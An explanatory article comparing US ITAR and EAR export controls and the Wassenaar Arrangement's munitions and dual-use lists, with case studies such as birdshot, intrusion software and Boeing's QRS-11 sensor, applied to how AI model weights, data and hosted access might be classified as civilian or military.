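# Munitions Lists, Dual-Use Lists and Commodity Jurisdiction as Models for Sorting AI into Civilian and Military Regimes

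## What export control classification decides

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. Unlike sanctions, which target particular countries, companies and people, an export control attaches to the item and generally applies whatever the destination, though licensing systems scrutinize the riskiest sales most closely, according to Global Sanctions' *Introduction to Export Controls*, a guide for exporters. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each use two lists, one for weapons and other military equipment and one for dual-use items. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, pathogens, lasers and high-end chips.

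In the United States, different departments run the two lists. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose list is the US Munitions List (USML). Anything on that list is a "defense article". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. The EAR's list is the Commerce Control List (CCL). Both regimes also cover the know-how for making or using a listed item, called technical data under the ITAR and technology under the EAR.

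An exporter therefore has to answer two questions, which *Jurisdiction and Classification*, Florida International University's guidance for its researchers, treats separately. Jurisdiction is which regulations govern the item, and classification is which entry in those regulations describes it. A howitzer falls under the ITAR, in Category II(a)(1) of the munitions list. A bolt-action hunting rifle falls under the EAR, in Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 0A501. The first digit of an ECCN gives the category and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software, E for technology.

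The munitions list takes precedence, so an exporter turns to the Commerce list only for items that State's list does not describe. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a part of the EAR, warns exporters not to rely on BIS classification rulings as proof that an item falls under Commerce's jurisdiction. A company can hold an ECCN from BIS and still turn out to be selling a defense article. State formally rules on whether an item is a defense article through a commodity jurisdiction determination.

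### What counts as an export

The legal term "export" covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including a crate of goods, an email, a video call, a download by someone overseas, or a laptop containing controlled files in a traveller's bag.

Export controls also cover some transfers that never cross a border. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a colleague on a work visa has made a deemed export.

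The EAR treats the export as going to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR treats it as going to every country where the colleague has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. If the colleague is a former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian, the export is to Canada under the EAR but to both Canada and China under the ITAR. The EAR rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot readily read. The ITAR has no such exclusion, because its opening part, the State Department's *Purpose and Definitions*, defines technical data to include software directly related to a defense article.

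Under both regimes, a company that sends unclassified data abroad with end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard has not exported it, as long as it does not deliberately store the data in certain embargoed countries. Under the EAR, however, anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release controlled technology or software, needs the same authorization as for handing over the technology or software itself.

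### The two regimes side by side

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act, section 38 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Agency | DDTC (State) | BIS (Commerce) |
| List | USML, 21 categories | CCL, ten categories |
| Default | Approval for every export unless an exemption applies | Depends on the entry, destination, recipient and use |
| Registration | Required of manufacturers and exporters | None |
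| Services | Approval for helping foreign persons make, repair or use a defense article | No general control; limits on US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction and certain military-intelligence uses |
| Exceptions | Limited exemptions, mostly closed to embargoed countries | A wider range of license exceptions |
| Foreign products with US content | Covered if they contain any ITAR content | Generally covered above 25% controlled content by value, or 10% for embargoed countries |
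| Maximum criminal penalty | $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation | The same |
| Maximum civil penalty | About $1 million per violation | About $365,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |

The penalty figures come from an undated Global Sanctions guide, and the two departments adjust the civil maximums for inflation. The regimes' criminal penalties hardly differ. For an ordinary exporter, the most important difference between the regimes is the default.

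Under the ITAR, a company needs DDTC's approval before exporting to any country, even a close ally, unless an exemption applies. State can refuse or revoke a license without prior notice when it considers this "advisable", and the regulations exclude such decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies.

Under the EAR, exporters look up whether they need a license. Each CCL entry lists its reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism, and a separate chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. If none applies to the destination, the exporter needs no license unless the recipient or use is prohibited. If one applies, a license exception may still cover the sale. The entry for the hunting rifle in *The Commerce Control List*, published in the eCFR, the government's online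 code of regulations, allows shipments of certain parts worth up to $500 under an exception for low-value goods.

The ITAR and the EAR treat services in fundamentally different ways. The ITAR definition of a defense service covers training and assisting foreign persons in almost anything one can do with a defense article, from design to demolition. It also covers military training of foreign forces, even when no article changes hands. The EAR mostly controls items, and it restricts what people do only in narrow fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the two systems for firearms, it also found that the departments differ in how they monitor end use and notify Congress.

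### Birdshot: the same pellets under two regimes

The wording of the munitions list can bring ordinary hunting supplies under military export controls. Category III names projectiles with tips or cores of tungsten, steel or beryllium copper alloy and gives a US Army rifle round as its example. Read literally, this wording also covered the steel and tungsten birdshot that many hunters use in place of lead.

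In August 2025 the State Department rewrote the entry as part of targeted revisions to the list (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025). The department reasoned that common lead-free birdshot offers no critical military or intelligence advantage and has no inherently military function. It also noted that Commerce places such ammunition in EAR99, the class for items that Commerce's control list doesn't describe. The change took effect on September 15, 2025.

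The new wording changed what a maker had to do, although the pellets were the same. Under the old wording, a maker that took it at face value had to register with DDTC, even if it sold only to American shops. It needed DDTC's approval, or an exemption, to ship a box to a dealer in Norway. It also needed approval to help a Norwegian factory produce the same pellets, because the help was a defense service. Under the new wording, it does not have to register, and it can ship to the dealer without a license and advise the factory without DDTC's approval. It is still subject to the limits that apply to any American product, on embargoed destinations, barred recipients and forbidden uses.

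The State Department set the cutoff by size. The exclusion in the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers steel or tungsten pellets only up to 0.230 inches in diameter.

### Items that no entry describes

Most ordinary commercial goods, including printer paper, are classified as EAR99, as the birdshot was. An exporter reaches this classification by elimination, after reading through the munitions list and the Commerce list and finding no entry that fits. As FIU points out, there is no list of EAR99 items to check.

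An EAR99 item is still "subject to the EAR", although the class is easily mistaken for an exemption. BIS uses the phrase to mean that it has authority over the item, whether or not an export needs a license. It can use that authority later by restricting a recipient or writing a new entry. It can also control an item temporarily under the 0Y521 series while it decides where the item belongs. Software that nobody thought to list therefore starts out lightly regulated, but BIS can change that without a new statute.

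### Published information

Both regimes largely exclude information that is already public, but they have different rules for how information becomes public. University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains the difference for the university's researchers.

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone makes it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the person posting it needs no permission. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

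The ITAR exclusion for information in the "public domain" applies to release through listed channels, which include bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The internet is not on the list. One channel covers release in any form, but only after the responsible government department approves it. The State Department has maintained that anyone who wants to make technical data public needs authorization first. Export Law Blog objected that the department had described the public domain very differently in the Bernstein litigation, a case about encryption code. So while putting a file online can free dual-use technology from control, doing the same with technical data on a missile may itself be a violation.

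The EAR and the ITAR also both exclude some fundamental research, but on different terms. The EAR excludes results that the researchers intend to publish, whether they work at a company or a university. The corresponding ITAR provision covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A private AI laboratory can therefore use the EAR exclusion for work it intends to publish, but it cannot use the ITAR provision. It also loses the EAR exclusion for any result it decides to keep proprietary.

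### The parts of an AI system

An AI model is several possible exports at once, and they need not share a classification. The best known are the model weights, the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, make up a trained model. It matters a good deal whether weights are software or technology. When BIS wrote an entry for certain weights in January 2025 it numbered the entry 4E091, and the E places them with technology. On that view, letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco copy the file would be a deemed export unless the entry provided otherwise. If weights were object code, it would not be. (The EAR still contained a provision on 4E091 in August 2026, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind it.)

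Both regimes have long covered software, so the source code for training or running a model is a more familiar case. Training data is classified by its contents. A scrape of public web pages raises few problems, but a collection of unpublished missile drawings is technical data, and training a model on it does not change that.

Training a model also takes know-how, such as how to filter the data, which settings keep a long training run stable, and what to do when a run fails. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and they can export it in conversation. If the model itself were a defense article, teaching a foreign army to operate it would be a defense service.

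A model's outputs are classified separately from the model. If a model in EAR99 produces working instructions for making a part on the munitions list, the text could be technical data because of its content. An explanation of general engineering principles of the kind taught in schools would not be technical data.

The last part is access to a hosted model, where a customer sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Global Sanctions, the usual position on cloud software is that such access is generally not an export if no executable software is transferred. That position came into dispute over AI models in June 2026.

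Classification matters for international governance because some proposed bodies would have authority over civilian AI only. Such a body needs a rule for what is civilian before it can inspect or license anything. Without one, each government would decide for itself, and could remove a model from the body's authority by calling it military. Export control offices have decades of practice in writing rules of this kind and applying them to difficult cases. When the State Department gave up jurisdiction over birdshot, the Commerce Department took it over under existing rules for items that no list describes, but a model outside an international civilian body's mandate might not fall under any other international regime.

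## How the Wassenaar Arrangement separates munitions from dual-use goods

Much of the Commerce Control List consists of controls that the United States has agreed on with 41 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Arrangement keeps a separate list for each category, so its members have to agree on which items count as military equipment.

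Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in 1996, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat in Vienna. The 42 members now include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not name China or Israel as members.

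The Arrangement is not a treaty and is not legally binding. Its members promise in the founding document, the Initial Elements, to control every item on both lists (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012), but each member does this through its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a particular license. Members also report to one another on transfers, or refused transfers, of certain dual-use items.

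The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so a single member can block a change to its lists. When a member proposes a change, the proposal goes to the Experts Group, which NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes as the body for list questions. The full membership then approves or rejects it at a plenary meeting each December.

### How the two lists describe an item

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has 22 entries, ML1 to ML22, which range from small arms through vehicles, aircraft and directed-energy weapons to software and technology. Most of them depend on what the designer intended. ML15, for example, covers cameras, image intensifiers and thermal imagers "specially designed for military use". Two cameras with the same resolution can therefore be classified differently if only one was designed for military use.

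The dual-use list has nine categories: special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine, and aerospace and propulsion. American ECCNs and EU classification numbers follow the list's numbering, so Wassenaar's entry 4.D.4 becomes 4D004.

Dual-use entries mostly rely on measurable performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) includes optical fiber more than 500 meters long that can withstand a stated tension, and digital computers "exceeding 70.0 Weighted TeraFLOPS". The second figure refers to a computer's "adjusted peak performance", or APP:

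APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is a fixed weighting of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole arrays of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. Suppose a computer has 24 non-vector processors that share memory, each with a peak rate of 10 trillion operations per second. Its APP is 24 × 0.3 × 10 = 72, which puts it on the list. With 23 processors, the APP is 69 and this entry does not apply. An exporter can calculate this from a specification sheet without considering anyone's intent.

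The formula also shows how a precise threshold can become outdated. It counts only 64-bit arithmetic, but developers mostly train and run AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip built to do only this shorter arithmetic could be very fast and still have an APP of zero.

Some products appear on both lists, and there the wording has to keep the two versions apart:

| Item | Munitions List | Dual-use list |
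|---|---|---|
| Gas masks | "specially designed or modified for military use" (ML7.f) | "not specially designed for military use" (1.A.4) |
| Hard body armor plates | Ballistic protection of level III or higher (ML13.d) | Level IIIA, the next grade down, or lower (1.A.5) |
| Software for attacking computers | "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations" (ML21.b.5) | Specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver "intrusion software" (4.D.4) |
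| Know-how | "required" to develop, produce, operate or maintain a munitions item (ML22) | "required" to develop, produce or use a dual-use item, as each category provides |

The Munitions List also uses measurements, as with the armor plates, and it identifies nerve agents such as sarin by their chemistry, whatever they were designed for. The dual-use list, in turn, often uses the term "specially designed".

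Most software under ML21 is listed because it is used to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment. ML21.c adds software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. ML21.b.3 is oddly broad because it covers software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if the software wasn't designed for that purpose.

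The members have never defined "specially designed". Both lists put defined terms in quotation marks, and this phrase appears without them. Under a statement of understanding the members adopted, undefined terms take their common or dictionary meaning. Each government decides for itself what counts as specially designed, and the United States has written its own long definition. As a result, two members can apply the same entry in good faith and classify the same component differently.

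### The selection criteria, applied to model weights

The members first approved criteria for choosing dual-use items in 1994, while still negotiating the Arrangement. Under the criteria published in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), a dual-use item must be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the Munitions List. The dual-use list therefore depends on the Munitions List. The members decide what counts as military equipment, then list the most important things a country would need to make or improve it.

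A government proposing an entry for model weights would first have to name the military capability they contribute to. Offensive cyber operations are the most direct candidate, since a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws helps people develop the software described in ML21. General usefulness is a much weaker ground, because a model that drafts memos and plans deliveries helps an army in the same way it helps a business, as does ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

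A candidate that passes this test then faces four more criteria.

*Foreign availability outside the member states.* China is not a member, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. Controlling models no better than these would deny a foreign army very little. A list entry makes sense only for models well ahead of what is freely available, and the members would have to keep raising the threshold, although they normally revise the lists once a year.

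Exports of model weights are hard to control effectively because an insider can copy the whole file and send it abroad without passing a customs officer. But a handful of companies hold the weights of the most capable closed models and have commercial reasons to guard them, and Wassenaar members agreed long ago that national controls should cover electronic transfers. General notes to the dual-use list exclude software and technology "in the public domain", so an entry written in the usual way would not cover openly published weights.

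The hardest criterion to apply to AI is the need for a clear and objective specification. The number of operations used to train a model is measurable, much as APP is, but it tracks capability only loosely. Developers learn to get more from the same computation, and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can change what a model does with little extra computation. Scores on tests of dangerous skills would measure the actual concern more directly, but they also depend on who runs the test, which tools the model has and how hard the tester tries.

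The criterion of control by another regime is no obstacle to listing a general-purpose model. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and two other groups cover missiles and nuclear goods, but a general-purpose model does not obviously fall under any of them.

The difficulties also arise with other technologies. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis, identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on technology controls: that governments can know whom to target, can control transfers and can define the controlled items. The last two assumptions are hard to sustain for model weights.

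If the members did list weights, they would have to choose a tier. The Sensitive List sits above the basic dual-use list and covers key elements of advanced conventional military capabilities. Within it, the Very Sensitive List covers elements essential to the most advanced capabilities. Members have committed to treating exports in this top tier with "extreme vigilance", and the recommended practice is to license each one case by case. Under the criteria for the Sensitive List, members should avoid including general commercially applied materials or components. By analogy, a model that businesses everywhere use would belong in the basic tier, where the Wassenaar Arrangement accepts general licenses and license exceptions.

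### Intrusion software, from Vienna to national law

The members came closest to this problem in December 2013, when they added entries concerning "intrusion software" to control hacking tools. As the law firm WSGR summarizes the American definition, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. It must also do something further, such as extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

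The members listed products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not the software itself, as BIS explained when it proposed an American version of the control in the Federal Register (2015). A separate entry covered the technology for developing intrusion software.

Security researchers and companies objected strongly to the rules. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's router often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and then sends the company an explanation. On a plain reading, that explanation was technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it was an export. Giving the same explanation to a foreign colleague in the same American office could be a deemed export. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an article in the online encyclopedia Safekipedia, Google and Facebook were among the companies that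 feared the rules would make security problems harder to find and fix.

Access Now, a digital rights organization, defended the control's structure, arguing that intrusion software itself would stay outside export controls. The rule, it said, applied to related products, such as the administration software customers use to run operations or a system that infects targets by tampering with their downloads. This was a fair answer to people who thought the rule covered every exploit, but it did not address the objection about know-how, because the technology entry directly covered the development of intrusion software.

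The later changes bear this out. BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. The preamble to the eventual American rule, on govinfo, describes three changes that the members published in December 2017:

- The entries for hardware and software now referred to "command and control", which tied them more closely to tools that people can use maliciously.
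- A note to the technology entry excluded exchanges for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", meaning the reporting of flaws and the handling of attacks.
- Another note excluded certain products that deliver authorized software updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls*, published in October 2021, put the revised control into American law. It listed the hardware under ECCN 4A005 and the software under 4D004, and a new license exception covered some exports. The members had taken four years to fix the wording, and the United States took nearly four more to adopt it. Concerns remained even then, and the questions in the Bureau's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) include whether companies would have to hand over undisclosed flaws to get a license and whether the rule might criminalize hacking.

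The two exclusions for security work depend on why people exchange information rather than on a performance threshold. A bug report and a sale to a spyware company may convey identical know-how. Any entry for AI models that can find software flaws would face the same difficulty, since defenders want that ability as much as attackers do.

### How the EU and the United Kingdom adopt the lists

The EU combines dual-use items from Wassenaar and the other control regimes into a single list, Annex I to its Dual-Use Regulation. The usual procedure for updating it, set out in the European Commission's *2024 update of the EU control list of dual-use items* (2024), is that the Commission adopts a new version, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and the text takes effect the day after publication. The list is binding and applies directly in every member state without national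 legislation, according to the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025).

The EU takes most of a year to update its dual-use list to match Wassenaar's. The 2025 version drew on the Wassenaar lists of December 5, 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). It came into force on November 15, 2025, less than three weeks before the next Wassenaar plenary opened.

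For military goods, the EU has a Common Military List that uses the ML numbers, but national governments apply it through their own laws and issue the licenses, using shared EU criteria. They issued more than 31,000 arms export licenses in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). An EU exporter therefore checks one common text to learn whether an item is dual-use, but consults national law and officials to learn whether it is military.

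The United Kingdom keeps its military list in Schedule 2 of the Export Control Order 2008 and its main dual-use list in an EU regulation that it retained after leaving the bloc. In Northern Ireland, the current EU regulation applies instead. The *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) prints the two lists together and marks which entries come from Wassenaar's sensitive tiers. The UK adopts changes agreed in Vienna through routine amendments. For example, *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) revised definitions and notes for seven munitions entries, including ML21, which covers software.

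### Russia and the controls outside the Arrangement

Consensus has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) states that the control regimes agreed only a limited number of changes in 2024 and attributes this to Russia's behavior. Russia and Ukraine had already recorded a narrower view of the Munitions List in a footnote, which describes it as "a reference list" for selecting dual-use goods.

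Governments that wanted new controls started adopting them without full agreement, a practice sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". The United Kingdom introduced an entry, PL9013, in April 2024, and Safekipedia names Spain as another country involved. The EU followed in 2025 with a list that includes items EU governments endorsed but the international regimes could not agree on unanimously, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the EU had not added such items before and that they carry numbers in a "500" series.

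The EU found a legal route to control items that the Wassenaar Arrangement itself had not added to its lists. The Commission may amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted, including as members of the control regimes. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which gave the Commission grounds to amend the list.

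The additions include quantum computers and, according to MLex's *EU’s dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies*, AI processors. According to Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list*, they brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already adopted many of the same controls. A Russian veto in Vienna no longer stops such governments from acting together, but the controls they adopt this way have less reach. Molnár describes the Wassenaar lists as a global standard that any country may copy, and the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside the Arrangement. An item that only a few allies control is missing from the lists those countries are encouraged to use.

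The Arrangement still functions, however. At the December 2025 plenary, the members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because they judged that these no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page gives the lists from that meeting as current. The members were due to meet again in December 2026, with South Korea as chair.

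None of the changes the chair announced in 2025 concerned AI models. The computer category of the 2022 list has no entry for them either, although it includes "neural computers", machines whose hardware can adjust the weights and number of connections between components based on past data. A neural network that runs as software on ordinary chips does not fit that description. Governments acting outside the Arrangement have listed the chips, and the United States wrote its January 2025 entry for model weights on its own.

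A model could still fall under an entry written for something else. If a developer fine-tunes a model to generate and deliver intrusion software, it may count as "specially designed or modified" for that purpose under 4.D.4, or under ML21 if the work is for a military's offensive cyber operations. The general-purpose base model would ordinarily fall under neither entry, even if it could already write some of the same code.

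## The US standard for treating an item as a munition

Exporters mostly work from the munitions list. When the State Department decides what to add to the list, with the Defense Department's concurrence, it also uses section 120.3 of the ITAR, a short policy statement on what makes something a defense article. The State Department has changed that section's standard twice, in 1993 and 2013.

### From military character to military advantage

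Before the 1993 change, officials based a designation primarily on whether they deemed an item "inherently military in character", the phrase used in the State Department's regulations in 1992. They also considered whether the item's main use was military, but a mix of military and civilian uses did not settle the question either way. Section 120.3 did not define military character, which left officials wide discretion.

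The 1993 standard gave civilian use more weight. The State Department explained in the Federal Register (1993) that it would now consider an item's civil applications, whether civilian products were functionally equivalent, and how significant its military or intelligence uses were. To be listed under the new text, an item had to be specifically designed or modified for a military application and meet one of two further conditions. Either it had no predominant civil applications and no civilian counterpart of equivalent performance, or its military or intelligence uses were significant enough to make control necessary, however large its civilian market.

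To judge predominance, officials compared the number and variety of an item's civil applications with those of its military applications. If the item was on the industrial list kept by COCOM, the Cold War forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement, they could treat it as a munition only when failing to do so would jeopardize significant American interests.

The present standard took effect in October 2013. Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* (2026), an item belongs on the US Munitions List if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". Officials consider the item's function and performance, and how other countries control it. They can also designate an item that matches the performance of something already on the list. Neither ground requires the item to be designed for military use or mentions civilian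 use.

The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) explains why the department abandoned the predominance test. Many exporters found predominant use "difficult or impossible" to know or track because military and civil markets change over a product's life. A sensor maker, for example, would have needed sales figures for both markets, and the test's result could have changed even if the sensor stayed the same.

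The differences are easiest to see with hypothetical items that are not yet on the list:

| Item | Before 1993 | 1993 to 2013 | Since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated army radio with no civilian equivalent | Probably a munition, given its military character | A munition, since it has no civil market or counterpart | Not a munition, because it no longer gives an advantage |
| A missile sensor that now sells mostly to airlines | Uncertain, since its origin and its main use point in different directions | A munition only if its military uses are significant enough to make control necessary | A munition if the advantage is critical, whoever buys it |
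| A purely commercial product that gives armies a critical advantage | Probably not a munition | Not a munition, since both routes required military design or modification | A munition |

The 2013 standard is therefore narrower for obsolete military equipment and wider for commercial technology, which could include AI models. Companies also have difficulty predicting how it will apply, because section 120.3 doesn't specify how large an advantage must be. The department compensates by writing measurable entries where it can. When commenters on a new category for gas turbine engines objected that commercial engines routinely met some of the proposed criteria, the department raised an altitude threshold from 40,000 to 50,000 feet.

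The older ideas survive in practice. In 2025 the State Department described the list as covering items that provide a critical advantage or, "in the case of weapons", have an inherently military function. An ordinary machine gun can therefore be listed without offering any special advantage. Officials also still consider civilian use. In the same 2013 rule that dropped the predominance test, the department left folding aircraft wings on the list partly because they had no demonstrated commercial application. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that in a later review of fire control, imaging and guidance equipment, the agencies looked for critical capabilities that were not "in normal commercial use".

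The State Department put large underwater drones on the list despite their commercial use. Commenters had told the department that oceanographers and the oil and gas industry used some of the models that the new entry would cover, including some of Kongsberg's HUGIN vehicles. The department kept the entry, with a threshold of 3,000 pounds, which it judged to be the minimum size for carrying significant weapons such as torpedoes or naval mines. It added a license exemption for some of the vessels because it also considered them highly suitable for research and certain commercial work.

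### Why the buyer's intended use does not decide

Under the regulations before 2013, an item's intended use after export was "not relevant" to whether it was a munition. Under the current note, intended use "by itself, is not a factor". This slightly softer wording may leave room to weigh intended use alongside other evidence, but a civilian customer is not enough to take an item off the list.

This rule makes sense for a regulator because the seller knows what a product can do but usually has to take the buyer's word for how it will be used, and the buyer may lie, change plans or resell it. If use decided an item's status, the same thermal camera would be a munition when an army bought it and an ordinary product when a fire brigade did, and its status could change with each new owner. Officials can examine use when they decide on a license, because by then they have a named buyer and destination.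 The State Department wanted to control the large underwater research drones because someone could easily use them as weapons after the sale.

The same reasoning applies to civilian products sold to armed forces. Many list entries cover only items "specially designed" for a controlled function or product, and whether an item meets that test depends on how it was developed. In 2013 the department confirmed that a first sale to a military customer, or even predominant use by military customers, does not make a product "specially designed". If a company sells the first units of a new commercial radio to an army, that sale alone does not make the radio a munition.

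### Category XXI: controlling an item before it has an entry

A technology may provide a critical advantage before any list entry covers it. Category XXI, the last on the munitions list, lets the State Department control such an item until it amends the appropriate category. The director of the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy decides what goes in, so companies don't have to work out whether their unlisted products belong there. Once an item is in the category, directly related technical data and services are controlled too.

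In the 1992 regulations, Category XXI covered only articles with "substantial military applicability" that had been specifically designed or modified for military purposes. The State Department removed the design condition in 2013, in line with its new standard, so the category can now include a commercial product with no military origin. Like Commerce's 0Y521 series, the category is meant to hold items temporarily, but its text sets no deadline for writing a permanent entry.

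### Category XI(b) and intelligence software

Listing software by what it does has proved difficult even where officials agree that it belongs on the list. Category XI covers military electronics, and its paragraph (b) covers systems for intelligence work on the electromagnetic spectrum, such as equipment that intercepts radio signals. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) rewrote the category, effective December 30 that year. The department then realized that exporters might read the new paragraph to exclude certain intelligence-analytics software, which it regarded as controlled all along. Its *Temporary Modification of Category XI of the United States Munitions List* (2015) restored the words that the rewrite had dropped.

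| | 1992 text | 2014 rewrite | Temporary text since July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | "Electronic systems or equipment" | "Electronic systems or equipment" | "Electronic systems, equipment or software" |
| Purpose | "intelligence, security, or military purposes" | "specially designed for intelligence purposes" | "specially designed for intelligence purposes" |
| Function | Collection, monitoring and other tasks, including "analysis and production of information" | "collect, survey, monitor, or exploit the electromagnetic spectrum" | "collect, survey, monitor, or exploit, or analyze and produce information from, the electromagnetic spectrum" |

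All three texts also cover equipment for counteracting such activities.

The 2014 wording fits a receiver well, since a receiver collects signals. An analytics program may never receive signals itself. It works on recordings, perhaps to pick out one voice or identify the radar that sent a pulse, and an exporter could reasonably conclude that the program was not "equipment" and did not collect anything. Another paragraph covers software directly related to the listed equipment, but a program that accepts recordings from any source may not be directly related to any particular receiver.

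The temporary text was due to expire on December 29, 2015. The State Department extended it to August 2017 and has kept renewing it since. In August 2026 it extended the text again, to August 30, 2028, while it continues to review the munitions list. If the department does nothing more, the 2014 wording will return on that date, after the temporary text has been in force for 13 years.

The department has not explained why a permanent entry is taking so long, and the delay doesn't prove that one is impossible to write. Officials also have little reason to hurry while they can keep renewing the temporary entry. But analytic software is harder to describe than a receiver, whose frequency range and sensitivity an entry can specify. Searching, sorting and matching data are ordinary functions of commercial software. An entry that leaves out analysis may miss the intelligence product, while one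 that includes it without a condition about purpose could cover a phone company's tool for finding faults in its network. The temporary text relies on the phrase "specially designed for intelligence purposes" to separate the two, so evidence about how a program was developed matters more than what the program does.

### Military parts inside civilian products

Under section 120.11(c) of the ITAR, as reproduced by the legal database Casemine, a defense article remains one after someone builds it into a product that is not on the munitions list, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise. The larger product does not become a defense article just because it contains one, but the owner cannot send it abroad without authorization for the part inside. In 2025 the State Department applied the rule to improvised bombs. Being an improvised bomb does not by itself put a device on the list,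 but a listed munition used as a component of one is still a defense article.

Boeing came into conflict with the department over this rule because of the QRS-11, a sensor about an inch across that measures how fast something is turning. It sold for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). The sensor was part of the Maverick missile's guidance system, and in 1993 the department determined that it had "significant military utility". Boeing also used it in the flight instruments of its airliners. The department charged that between 2000 and 2003 Boeing had shipped 94 jets containing the sensor abroad without a license, 19 of them to China. Boeing had continued after the department told it to stop, because its lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction. Its executives also argued that an enemy could get the sensor more easily than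 by buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart.

The government largely accepted the practical argument. In January 2004 the State Department created an exception for such sensors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) brought two versions of the QRS-11 under the Bureau's control, but only when they were part of a standby instrument system for civil aircraft or due to be built into one. Other QRS-11 sensors, and the technology for making them, stayed under the State Department. In 2006 Boeing still agreed to a $15 million fine for its earlier exports and acknowledged that the State Department has the authority to decide what is a defense article. Two other companies, Goodrich and L-3, settled related charges for $7 million, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars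 in QRS-11 Penalties*.

The EAR instead usually applies a de minimis rule, which covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for embargoed countries. Suppose a French company sells a $100,000 instrument containing $15,000 of controlled American parts. Those parts are 15% of the value, so the EAR covers a sale to Iran but not a sale to Brazil. If the instrument also contains a $500 defense article, the company needs State Department authorization for either sale.

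A percentage is easy to calculate, and it lets foreign manufacturers buy American parts without bringing everything they make under American law. But it is a poor guide to military value: the QRS-11 accounted for about 0.003% of the price of a $60 million jet. BIS therefore set no minimum share for the sensor, so any foreign-made standby instrument or airliner containing it remained subject to the EAR. BIS treats some other sensitive content similarly. For most items in the "600 series", which are less sensitive military items on the Commerce list, the threshold is zero for countries under a US arms embargo and 25% elsewhere, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*.

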